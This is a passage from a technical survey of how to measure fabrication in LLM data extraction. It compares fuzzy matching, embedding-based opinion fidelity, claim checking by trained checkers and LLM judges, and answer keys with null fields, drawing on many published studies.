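A value such as "negative" or a relation from a fixed list rarely appears in the source, so searching for it makes little sense. Evaluators can instead ask the model for a passage that supports the value and search for that. This lets the model standardize the values it records while keeping them linked to the source.

Acharya and colleagues did this for climate science. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper as a PDF and returned triples, such as a climate model and one of its components, each with a supporting passage. A separate program converted the PDF into plain text, and fuzzy matching compared the passage with that text on a scale from 0 to 100%. If the similarity was below the threshold, they counted the triple as a hallucination:

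| Threshold | All passages | Without table and figure text |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Loosening the threshold from 80% to 70% lowered the rate by 1.6 points, while leaving out passages that described tables and figures lowered it by 6.3 points. Gemini and the conversion program had read the tables differently, so a passage could match Gemini's reading of the page and still be missing from the plain text. Most of the apparent hallucination therefore came from differences between the two readings of the source. The lower figures better estimate how often Gemini invented ordinary prose, but they don't measure how often it misread a table.

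The prompt also contributed to the mismatch. It told the model to replace words like "it" and "this model" in its passages with the full names, which makes each passage easier to understand on its own. An exact search would have penalized the model for following this instruction.

In the full pipeline, the search removed 1,014 triples whose passages it couldn't match. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that served as the evaluator, judged 835 of them (82%) correct, compared with about 95% of the triples that survived the search. Triples with unmatched passages were therefore more likely to be wrong, but most seemed correct. The 82% may be too high, because the evaluator compared each triple with the passage that the first model had supplied. If the first model had invented both, and they agreed, the evaluator would have judged the triple correct. Acharya and colleagues defend the search because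 it ensured that a reader could trace each final triple to a passage in the paper, although it had no effect on the final share of correct triples.

### The Opinion Fidelity Rate

The loosest method doesn't require any words in common. Nie and Sun's Opinion Fidelity Rate (OFR) compares meanings by means of embeddings, vectors like those that HADSF uses to group similar aspects. It works as follows:

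1. Convert each token of the extracted opinion into a vector, and average the vectors. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the average is ψ(x) = (1/T) Σₜ φ(xₜ), where φ is the embedding function.
2. Do the same for every continuous stretch of the review that is about as long as the opinion. If the opinion has L tokens, the stretches have between L − 2 and L + 2.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the opinion's vector and that of each stretch. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
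4. Keep the highest value. If the opinion occurs verbatim in the review, ignoring capitals, set the value to 1.

For an opinion o and a review r, the result is

SemSim(o, r) = max_w cos(ψ(o), ψ(w))

where w runs over the stretches from step 2. OFR averages this first over the opinions in each record and then over the records:

OFR = (1/|S|) Σ_s (1/|s|) Σ_o SemSim(o, r)

S and |s| mean the same as in the formula for ADR, and every review again counts equally. Unlike with ADR, a higher value is better.

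The attraction of this method is that it can give credit for rewording. If a model writes "very quick" where the reviewer wrote "incredibly fast", an exact search finds nothing, whereas the embeddings of the two phrases should be close. Nie and Sun report these values for their ten models:

| Model | Musical instruments | Industrial products | Yelp restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.7256 | 0.7201 | 0.9449 |
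| Llama 8B | 0.9121 | 0.8770 | 0.9892 |
| Llama 70B | 0.9852 | 0.9828 | 0.9896 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.9007 | 0.9284 | 0.9276 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.7273 | 0.7727 | 0.9450 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9199 | 0.9161 | 0.9515 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.9153 | 0.9361 | 0.9555 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.9667 | 0.9782 | 0.9904 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.8480 | 0.8485 | 0.8743 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 0.9289 | 0.9366 | 0.9305 |

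Scores range from 0.7201 to 0.9904. The largest model in each ordinary family scored highest, which suggests that OFR reflects how closely a model follows the review. However, the smallest Qwen model easily beat the next size up on two of the three sets.

### The laptop review again

The laptop record comes from the model and the set of reviews with the lowest OFR in the table. Two of its three opinions, "incredibly fast" and "and the price feels a bit high", occur verbatim in the review and score 1. The score of "Good quality for price" depends on the embedding function. If it is, say, 0.7, then

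OFR = (1 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.90

That is about Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on musical instruments. It would look respectable in the table, even though one opinion in three is invented and reverses the reviewer's view of the price. An exact search flags one in three, which is the correct count here.

The gap arises because OFR is an average similarity and not a rate of fabrication. Let f be the share of opinions that don't occur verbatim, and let x be their average similarity to the review. Then

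OFR = 1 − f(1 − x)

In the laptop record, f is 1/3 and x is 0.7. The lowest value in the table, 0.7201, could mean that 56% of the opinions weren't verbatim and had an average similarity of 0.5, or that 93% weren't and had an average of 0.7. In either case, OFR doesn't separate faithful rewordings from inventions. An evaluator could instead count the opinions below a similarity threshold, but would have to test the threshold against human judgements, as with fuzzy matching.

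### Why invented opinions score so high

A similarity of 0.7 for an invented opinion may sound generous, but several features of SemSim push scores upward. One is the search for the best stretch. If each word is one token, the laptop review has 29 tokens and "Good quality for price" has four. That gives 130 stretches of two to six tokens, and only the most similar one counts. Suppose each stretch had a 1% chance of scoring above 0.8 by accident. If the stretches were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

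1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

A 90-word review has 435 stretches, and the chance rises to 0.99. Real stretches overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a longer review still offers more chances of an accidental match. The Yelp reviews average 90 words, compared with 43 for musical instruments and 35 for industrial products, and eight of the ten models had their highest OFR on Yelp. Length is only a possible explanation, because restaurant reviews may also be easier to quote.

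The embedding function matters even more. Parupudi (2026) explains in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* that the vectors of some language models, including BERT and GPT-2, bunch together in a narrow cone, so that even two random sentences look similar. With embeddings like these, an entirely invented record could still have a high OFR. Nie and Sun refer to φ only as "the embedding function". Their lowest scores suggest that its vectors are not extremely bunched, because an OFR of 0.72 would hardly be possible if unrelated texts scored 0.95. But without knowing what unrelated texts score, readers can't tell how bad 0.72 is or compare it with an OFR computed with a different function.

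Parupudi found that cosine similarity works well on embeddings spread evenly in all directions, which most models trained to compare texts produce. That finding is about ranking similar pairs above dissimilar ones. OFR averages the raw similarity values, so its accuracy depends on the values themselves as well as their order.

Averaging the token vectors causes a further problem because the average doesn't depend on their order. The reviewer wrote that the battery life is "too short for long hours of work". If φ gives each word a fixed vector, the phrase "too long for short hours of work" has exactly the same average and a similarity of 1. Most modern embedding models adjust each word's vector to its neighbours, so word order still has some effect on the average. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, used pairs of Wikipedia texts to measure how much information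 averaging destroys, on a scale from 0 to 1. BERT scored 0.396, but two models derived from it and trained for comparing texts scored only 0.029 and 0.018. This is good evidence that averaging seldom makes unrelated texts look alike in such models, but weaker evidence about phrases that differ only in word order, which random pairs of Wikipedia texts would hardly ever contain.

Even models trained to compare texts handle negation poorly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and one gave them equal scores. The negation scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Over a larger set of sentence pairs, the models did better with the closest paraphrases, which scored higher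 than the negation about 77% of the time. Looser paraphrases scored higher about half the time. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Two long sentences about scholarship funding differed by two words and had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

This is a serious weakness for reviews, because an opinion and its opposite usually share a topic and most of their words. Cao reduced the problem by giving more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation, but OFR as Nie and Sun define it has no such correction.

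### What a match leaves unchecked

OFR measures only the opinion in each triple. Suppose the model had recorded "incredibly fast" as a negative opinion about the price. OFR would be 1 because the opinion is verbatim, and ADR would be 0 because "price" is on the list. The triple would be false but have a perfect score on both metrics. Neither better embeddings nor a return to exact search would catch the error, because it is in how the triple combines the words.

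A quotation that appears in the source can still be too short to support the value next to it. In the study of clinical questions, Zhang and colleagues found that 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims came with at least one quotation that was in the guidelines, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. One claim recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", while the quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the timing. When another model searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, which shows that Claude Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little and had seldom invented anything.

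These claims were whole sentences with several details each, so the gap is probably smaller for triples. In the climate study, a language model rejected 4,573 of the 27,900 triples that had passed the search, or 16%, because it couldn't confirm them from the passage. But when Acharya and colleagues gave a sample of triples to three human annotators, a majority accepted 79% of those that the language model had rejected. One of these stated that the climate model FIO-ESM v2.0 has a component called CLM4.0. The quoted passage mentions an upgrade to CLM4.0 but doesn't name the climate model, which is clear only from the surrounding text.

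## Fabrication as a claim the source does not support

To check whether FIO-ESM v2.0 has a component called CLM4.0, we have to check the whole triple, not just each name. Every record is a claim of this kind, and it can be false even when all its parts are in the source. Suppose a discharge letter prescribes 5 mg of one drug and 50 mg of another, and the doses are swapped in the record. Both drugs are in the hospital's catalogue, and the letter contains both drugs and both doses, so the record passes a vocabulary check and a text search. A nurse who relied on it would give ten times the prescribed dose of the first drug. To catch the error, someone has to check whether the letter supports each pairing of drug and dose.

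Checking claims should also rescue true records that the other methods reject, such as the triple in which Walt Disney "directed" *The Gallopin' Gaucho*.

### From a record to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each field or triple into a sentence that can be true or false. A dose field containing "5 mg" becomes "The letter prescribes 5 mg of drug A".
2. Give the sentence and the source to a checker, which can be a person or a model.
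3. Label the sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable (neither supported nor contradicted).
4. Divide the number of supported sentences by the total.

The result is claim-level precision, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share of claims the model fabricated. If a field contains a paragraph, step 1 also includes splitting it into atomic claims, which state one fact each. The method comes from research on long answers. FActScore (2023) splits an answer into atomic facts and checks each one. RAGAS (2024), a toolkit for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, works similarly.

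Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *GenRES*, brought the idea to extracted relations. A triple is already small, so they check it as it stands. For a source D and a set of extracted triples T,

factualness = (1/|T|) Σ_τ [τ is supported by D]

where the bracket is 1 if the source supports the triple τ and 0 if it doesn't. Like any precision score, this ignores omissions, so a model can score 1 by extracting a single safe fact.

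The three triples from the laptop review become three claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The reviewer praises the laptop as good quality for its price | contradicted |
| The reviewer praises the laptop's performance as incredibly fast | supported |
| The reviewer complains that the price feels a bit high | supported |

Precision is 2/3, so one claim in three is unsupported. An exact search gave the same count, but a claim check should also reject opinions that are copied verbatim but recorded with the wrong aspect or sentiment.

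The wording in step 1 affects the label. If the first claim said only that the laptop is good quality, a lenient checker might accept it, because the reviewer calls the laptop fast and lightweight. The contradiction is clear only when the sentence includes the price and attributes the opinion to the reviewer.

Even then, another checker might call the claim unverifiable, because a price can feel high and still be fair. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, shows how hard it is to tell refuted claims from unverifiable ones. Human experts reviewed 99 verdicts by an LLM judge, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient evidence". The experts' own counts were 37, 24 and 38, and they often disagreed with the judge about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. A fabrication rate can avoid this problem by combining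 "refuted" and "insufficient evidence", since both mean that the source doesn't support the claim.

### Trained checkers and LLM judges

Evaluators who can't read every source themselves can use one of two kinds of automatic checker. The first is a model trained specifically to recognize entailment, which means that the claim must be true if the source is. As Malin and colleagues describe, such checkers usually sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral, which correspond to the three labels above. FactCC (2020), SummaC (2022) and AlignScore (2023) are early examples, and MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4.

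The other kind is an LLM judge, a general model instructed through a prompt. Jiang and colleagues prompt the judge to answer "true" or "false" and give it three worked examples. In one, the source describes *Moby-Dick* as featuring a ship named Pequod, whose crew pursue a giant white whale. The triple describes the book as being about "a whale named Pequod", so the correct answer is "false". *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) includes another test, in which a claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The judge correctly finds that the textbook doesn't support the claim, even though the two share most of their vocabulary.

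Trained checkers and LLM judges often report results on different scales. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) had to rescale a trained checker's probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, to compare them with LLM judges' marks from 1 to 5. Thresholds don't carry over even between tools that report a "faithfulness" score on the same scale. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) found that DeepEval's scores clustered at 0 and 1, while UpTrain's also clustered around 0.4 and 0.6.

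The usual test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

Random guessing scores 50%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system sold by their company that combines the answers of three models. It scored 79.51% on the full test set of 29,320 claims. The best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026 scored 79.45%, a difference well within the margin of error. The top five places on the leaderboard belonged to "decision models", a new type that answers a fixed question with a probability and writes no text.

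A score near 80% leaves many errors. The combined system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepted 89.1% but caught only 66.6%. That model did especially badly on summaries of long news articles, where it caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims. The combined system caught 33, and most of the additional claims it caught had a single wrong detail, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity. These errors resemble the swapped doses, so current checkers often miss the errors that make claim checking attractive. Triples should be easier to check than summaries of several sentences, though, because there is less correct material around the error. Hobbs and Hinson attribute part of their gain to checking one sentence at a time.

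Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can also make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy was 73.27% for Jev and 73.83% for Astra, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. An extraction system would therefore seem to fabricate less when checked by Jev than by Astra.

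### How checker errors distort the rate

Let f be the true share of fabricated claims, c the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, and k the share of supported claims that it accepts. The share it flags is then

m = f·c + (1 − f)(1 − k)

Suppose an extraction model fabricates 5% of its claims and the checker has the combined system's average rates, c = 0.772 and k = 0.819. Then m = 0.039 + 0.172 = 0.21, so the evaluator would report a fabrication rate of 21%, and fewer than one in five flagged claims would be real fabrications. A real difference of ten percentage points between two extraction models would shrink to about six, because differences in f are multiplied by c + k − 1, which is 0.59 here.

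This is probably too gloomy for extraction. On the collection it handled best, the combined system had c = 0.853 and k = 0.960, which would turn 5% into 8%. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people re-examine cases in which language models disagreed with the labels of two older benchmarks, and the models' accuracy rose when the new labels replaced the old ones. Still, when fabrication is rare, wrongly rejected claims can easily outnumber real fabrications. An evaluator who knows c and k for the task at hand can correct for this:

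f = (m + k − 1) / (c + k − 1)

Published values of c and k won't do for this purpose, because they varied widely even among the eleven collections.

### Factualness in GenRES

Jiang and colleagues used factualness to compare three ways of extracting relations with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a model that is now long out of date. In closed extraction, the model received a pair of names and chose a relation from a list. In semi-open extraction, it received the lists of relations and types of thing but had to find the names itself. In open extraction, it had no lists. They tested all three on medical abstracts about chemicals and diseases (CDR) and on *New York Times* articles (NYT10m):

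| Method | Factualness, CDR | Factualness, NYT10m |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 64.4% | 72.3% |
| Semi-open | 62.0% | 33.7% |
| Open | 96.8% | 84.0% |
| Human annotations | 93.5% | 84.1% |

Restricting the model to a permitted vocabulary seems to have caused fabrication here. In one closed extraction, the model had to choose a relation from the list, so it recorded Toronto as a "place founded" for the businessman Peter Munk, which the text didn't support. Ontology conformance would count this as a success, although it is the same error as recording a complaint about the battery under "price".

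The size of the effect is less certain because GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct also checked the triples. It may have accepted triples in its own words more readily than those using the terse relations on the lists. It also rejected 6.5% of the human annotations for CDR and 15.9% of those for NYT10m. Some of the rejected annotations were clearly wrong, such as several that treated the company Barrick Gold as a person. Others may have been correct, and the score doesn't show whether the annotation or the checker was wrong.

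Factualness also seems to penalize empty output. The model Galactica extracted almost nothing from one set of long documents, apparently because they didn't fit into its input, and scored 0.0%. A reader could conclude that it fabricated everything. Reporting the number of extracted triples next to the score, as Jiang and colleagues do, prevents that misreading.

### Nursing notes

A more recent study, *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied claim-level precision to records in everyday use at a hospital in Taiwan. Nurses dictate in a mixture of Mandarin and English, and the speech recognition program Whisper transcribes the recording. GPT-4o then arranges the text into a note with four fields: data, action, response and teaching. The nurse reviews the note before uploading it.

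Su and colleagues tested the system on 327 dictated notes. They joined each note's four fields into a single text. RAGAS split this text into claims and used GPT-4o to check each claim against a human transcript of the recording. They call the share of unsupported claims the hallucination rate.

| Text given to GPT-4o | Mean hallucination rate | Notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 2.35% | 28 (8.56%) |
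| Whisper, trained on nurses' speech | 2.51% | 26 (7.95%) |
| Whisper, without that training | 8.98% | 65 (about 20%) |

The first row measures GPT-4o's own additions, because in that row GPT-4o worked from the same transcript that the checker used. The other rows also include speech recognition errors. If Whisper misheard the name of a drug and GPT-4o copied the wrong name, the claim still counted as a hallucination. That is reasonable for judging the whole system, but it means the rise to 8.98% doesn't show that GPT-4o fabricated more.

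Most notes had no detected fabrication and a few had a lot, so the mean makes the problem look more evenly spread than it was. With human transcripts, the mean share of unsupported claims was 2.35% over all notes, and 8.56% of notes were flagged. These figures imply that, on average, about 27% of the claims in a flagged note were unsupported.

Su and colleagues define a strict threshold for flagging a note (precision below 1.00) and a relaxed one (below 0.95). For each input, they report only the share of notes with at least one hallucination, which corresponds to the strict threshold. The relaxed threshold would probably have given similar results. A note with n claims, one of them unsupported, has a precision of 1 − 1/n, which reaches 0.95 only if n is at least 20. The transcripts averaged about 45 Chinese characters, English words and numbers in total, so few notes are likely to contain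 20 claims. The choice of threshold matters for longer records. A discharge summary with 40 claims and one wrong dose has a precision of 0.975, so only the strict threshold would flag it.

The low rates call for some caution because GPT-4o both wrote the notes and judged them, and it may have missed its own errors. Senior nurses reviewed drafts informally, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that nobody formally counted the errors. Joining the four fields also removed the record of which field each statement was in, so if GPT-4o filed a nurse's action under "response", the claim would still match the transcript. Su and colleagues scored the choice of fields separately and found an F1 of 0.82 for the trained version of Whisper.

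### How far judges agree

All these figures depend on the checker's verdicts, and another checker might reach different ones. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the same 1,000 profiles with identical prompts. MatrAIx simulates the users of digital products, and it bases some of them on profiles extracted from texts by or about real people, such as biographies and product reviews. The two models scored each profile from 1 to 5 on five criteria. On claim validity, which measures whether each value is defensible given the evidence cited for it, GPT-5.5's scores averaged 3.433 and Claude's averaged 3.937.

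A gap of 0.50 is large on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. If one team scored its extraction system with GPT-5.5 and another used Claude, the second team's system could look clearly better even if it was no better. GPT-5.5 gave higher marks than Claude for coverage, which concerns omissions, so it wasn't simply the harsher judge.

Six people also rated 100 of the profiles, and their average for claim validity was 4.105. Claude's rating was within one point of the human average for 92% of these profiles and GPT-5.5's for 69%, so Claude seems the better substitute for these raters. But the people saw a simplified record and shorter instructions, and being within one point is easy when most human ratings are 4 or 5.

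Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate. The two models agreed most closely on coverage, where 99.2% of their scores were within one point. But according to Li and colleagues' description, the prompt contained the extracted record and its cited evidence without the full source, so the judges could hardly tell what the record had left out.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why verdicts differ. The benchmark tests long answers with citations, but its automatic judge checks whether a source supports a claim, as in extraction. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions in around ten hours. They agreed on 92.5% of the claims. The automatic judge matched their consensus on 87.9%, which is probably not much worse, since a sample of this size has a margin of error of about six points.

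Most of the disagreements, both among people and between people and the judge, were about how strict to be. One annotator wanted the source to use the claim's terminology, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. The humans considered a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck supported, but the judge rejected it because it included sample questions for teachers that aren't in the book. For a legal case about the trademark "Fish-Fri", the judge accepted a general rule about puns that the human annotator thought went beyond what the court had said.

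Some disagreements arose simply because the judge had too little text. SAFE, an older judge that receives only the snippets a search engine returns, agreed with the humans on 81.8% of claims. Too little text was the problem in about half the cases that SAFE got wrong and Fan and colleagues' judge got right. The rejected triple about FIO-ESM v2.0 probably failed for the same reason, so a checker should receive the whole source where possible.

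### Rubrics, audits and several judges

If strictness causes most of the disagreement, evaluators can reduce it by writing down the standard. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), the judge Llama 3.3 often called a claim false because it contained a rounded number. The researchers had deliberately allowed rounding, so they added this to the judge's prompt. Neither allowing nor forbidding rounding is correct in general, because rounding is harmless in a summary of population statistics but not in an invoice total.

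A written rule still leaves room for interpretation. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an LLM judge and a person applied the same procedure to 521 fields of bibliographic records. They agreed on 80.4%, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. The correction matters because, if 95% of claims are supported, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a person on 95% of them, but its kappa is 0. Much of the disagreement came from two fields, the type of publication and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a document). For example, the judge marked every mismatch in type as wrong, whereas the person gave partial credit for related types. Without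 these two fields, kappa rose to 0.84. Excluding the hardest fields afterwards inflates the judge's score, but it also shows where the rubric needed examples.

A large enough human audit can measure how well the judge follows the rubric. If a judge agrees with people on about 88% of claims, estimating that figure to within three points takes about 450 claims. Estimating how many fabrications the judge misses is harder because fabrications are rare. At a 5% fabrication rate, a random sample of 500 claims contains only about 25 fabrications, which leaves a margin of error of around 16 points on the share caught. It helps to sample equal numbers of claims the judge accepted and rejected, as *LLMpedia* does for its three labels, and then weight the results by how common each verdict is.

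In small projects, people can check every item the model extracts. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted 78 legal issues from 50 court judgments, and four of them (5%) were marked as absent from the judgment by at least one of two annotators. With so few issues, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

Using several judges is cheaper than a large audit. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, had two language models assess each study without seeing each other's answers. A third model settled the fields where they disagreed. Hobbs and Hinson's results suggest that such panels help, but only modestly. Combining three models raised balanced accuracy by 1.66 and 2.17 points over two of the models used alone. The gain over the third, measured on a sample of claims, was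 0.37 points, which could be chance. The panel was most useful for identifying easy cases. When the two cheaper models both confidently accepted a claim, as they did for 20% of claims, they were right 98.7% of the time.

A panel can't correct an error that all its members make, and neither can a single judge that misreads the source the same way the extractor did. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 to 0.80 for agreement between an LLM judge and human evaluators on records extracted from technical documents about Ethernet switches. The extraction model sometimes recorded parameter settings as separate steps of a test procedure. The judge accepted these records, and the error was discovered only because people had checked them too.

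## Fabrication as a value where the answer key has none

People found the Ethernet error by comparing the records with the documents. If they write down the correct record as they read, software can compare any number of later extractions with it. This comparison is trivial when an extraction gives a value for a field that the correct record leaves empty. For example, the maintenance report about the overheated motor gives no cause, so nobody has to decide whether "cooling system failure" is a fair paraphrase.

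A null field is one that the answer key marks as having no value in the source. This measure counts any value the model puts in a null field as a fabrication. This is the clearest case of fabrication, since the model has answered a question that the document leaves open. A mismatch in another field may be a misreading or just a different date format, but any value in a null field is wrong. The software only has to check whether the field is empty, so it needs no threshold or LLM judge.

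The check also catches fabricated values built from the source's own words. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drug companies Bayer and Roche extracted details of old animal studies from their archives. Some reports mentioned "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" without naming the company that supplied them, and the model recorded Mauritius as the supplier. This value would probably pass a fuzzy search, because "Mauritian" is in the report, but it fails against an answer key with a null in the supplier field.

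### Present, null and missing

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, set out the possible errors most carefully. Their benchmark has 35 PDF documents, including credit agreements, CVs and company filings, and human annotators spent 67.9 hours writing the answer keys. A field can be present (it has a value), null (it is explicitly empty) or missing (it doesn't appear in the output at all). Comparing the key with the output gives six combinations:

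| | Output has a value | Output has null | Field missing from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key has a value** | correct or wrong value | omission | omission |
| **Key has null** | fabrication | correct | nothing invented, but the record is incomplete |

Ferguson and colleagues name two of these errors. They call a missing field an omission when the key has a value, and they call a value a hallucination when the key has null. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) likewise counts a null as a missing value when the key has a value.

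Ferguson and colleagues want to distinguish the two errors, but their published results don't. They report only how often the output was valid and how many fields passed. Six leading models of the time produced valid records in 51% of attempts, but only 4.6% of all fields passed, mainly because no model produced a valid record for company filings with 369 fields. In the valid records, 72.9% of fields passed. The other 27.1% could be wrong values, omissions or fabrications, so a reader can't tell whether these models should be more or less cautious about filling fields.

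Some benchmarks can't measure null-field fabrication. Tenckhoff and colleagues tested 22 models on 995 messages, such as requests for sick leave, and made sure each message contained all the required information. The answer keys therefore have no null fields. A model that always fills every field would lose no points for doing so on this benchmark, although it would invent a value whenever a real message left out a detail.

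### What to divide by

Even when the answer key includes null fields, the fabrication rate depends on the denominator. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* (Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 20 papers that used sensors to measure things like air pollution. For each sensor, GPT-4o had to fill in 38 fields, such as manufacturer, battery type and warranty length, and write "N/A" if the paper didn't give the information. Two experts made the answer key.

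This is a good test of null fields because papers seldom describe their sensors in detail. The experts found a manufacturer for 61% of the 36 sensors and a battery type for none of them. On average, a sensor had about 8 filled fields and 30 null ones.

Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the number of null fields that GPT-4o filled, divided by all 38 fields. They could compute it for the 29 sensors that GPT-4o found. The median was 2.63%, or one invented value per sensor. The mean was 3.54%, or 39 invented values in total, 16 of them for four sensors in a single paper. These figures are approximate, because the accuracy reported for those four sensors (0.97) allows only one error each, not four.

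The trouble with this denominator is that it includes filled fields, where this kind of error can't occur. The two possible rates are related as follows:

share of all fields = (null fields / all fields) × share of null fields that the model filled

Three invented records show the effect. Each has 38 fields, and in each the model makes up one value:

| Record | Filled fields | Null fields | Invented values | Share of all fields | Share of null fields |
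|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8 | 30 | 1 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Mixed | 19 | 19 | 1 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Dense | 34 | 4 | 1 | 2.6% | 25.0% |

The sparse record resembles the sensors, so the choice of denominator makes little difference. Dividing by null fields instead of all fields would raise the median from 2.63% to about 3.3% and the mean from 3.54% to about 4.5%. But in the dense record, the model invented a value at one of only four opportunities, which is not apparent from the share of all fields. By that measure, a model that filled every field would have a fabrication rate of 78.9% on the sparse record and just 10.5% on the dense one.

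Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues mention the alternative, but they chose the fixed denominator because the number of null fields varies from sensor to sensor and they wanted to compare sensors. Their rate is also useful to people who use the database, since it is the share of entries that are invented. However, it isn't a good measure of how readily a model invents values, and it can't be compared with the rate from another schema. The share of null fields that the model fills is better for both purposes, provided the evaluator pools enough records, because with only four null fields a single invention moves the rate by 25 percentage points.

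### Questions without an answer

A test can also consist entirely of opportunities to fabricate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used a method called RIKER, which creates the answers before the documents. It fills a database with made-up facts, uses templates to turn them into documents, and generates questions from the same database. No language model writes the documents or marks the answers.

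Some of the questions are traps. They ask about things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about optional details that a particular document lacks. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong, so it corresponds to dividing by null fields alone. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and gave each one the settings that suited it best:

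| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% | GLM 4.5 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% | GLM 4.5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% | Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B |

The median model at 32,000 tokens fabricated an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested fabricated answers to more than 10% of them.

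Part of this rise comes from a change in which models were tested. Seven models had rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens, but Roig tested only two of them at 200,000, because the others didn't support documents of that length. Both started at 7.04%. Qwen3 Next rose to 7.99% and then 10.25%, while GLM 4.6 rose to 13.75% and then 69.53%. Longer documents usually led to more fabrication, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the model.

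Temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, mattered less than users might expect. A higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, although a common recommendation for factual work is to set it to zero.

The best argument for testing null fields separately is that some models that were good at finding facts often fabricated answers when a fact was absent. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 4 Maverick correctly answered 96.7% of the questions about facts in a single document, compared with 94.1% for GLM 4.6. But it fabricated answers to 28.7% of the trap questions, which asked about absent facts, compared with 7.0% for GLM 4.6. Maverick would have scored slightly higher than GLM 4.6 on a benchmark in which every field has a value.

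These models are no longer the strongest available, and answering questions differs from filling in a record. A question about a person's salary implies that the person exists and has one, while a field marked "optional" suggests that it may stay empty. Fabrication rates in extraction could therefore be lower.

The Bayer study is closer to ordinary extraction and used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to fill 44 fields for each of 205 studies. Precision, the share of extracted values that match the key, averaged 96.2% over the fields. It was 32.5% for the method of anaesthesia, which the reports often left out. The model may have guessed when a report gave no method, but the field may also have been hard, since the model missed many of the methods in the key (recall was 55.7%).

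Vieira-Vieira and colleagues gave their LLM judge a separate label for a value extracted where the key had none, but they then counted these cases together with wrong values as "false positives", so they report no rate for null fields. Precision for anaesthetics at Roche was 72% to 73%, and one recurrent error was confusing the anaesthetic with the drug used to kill the animal.

### A faithfulness score that ignores the source

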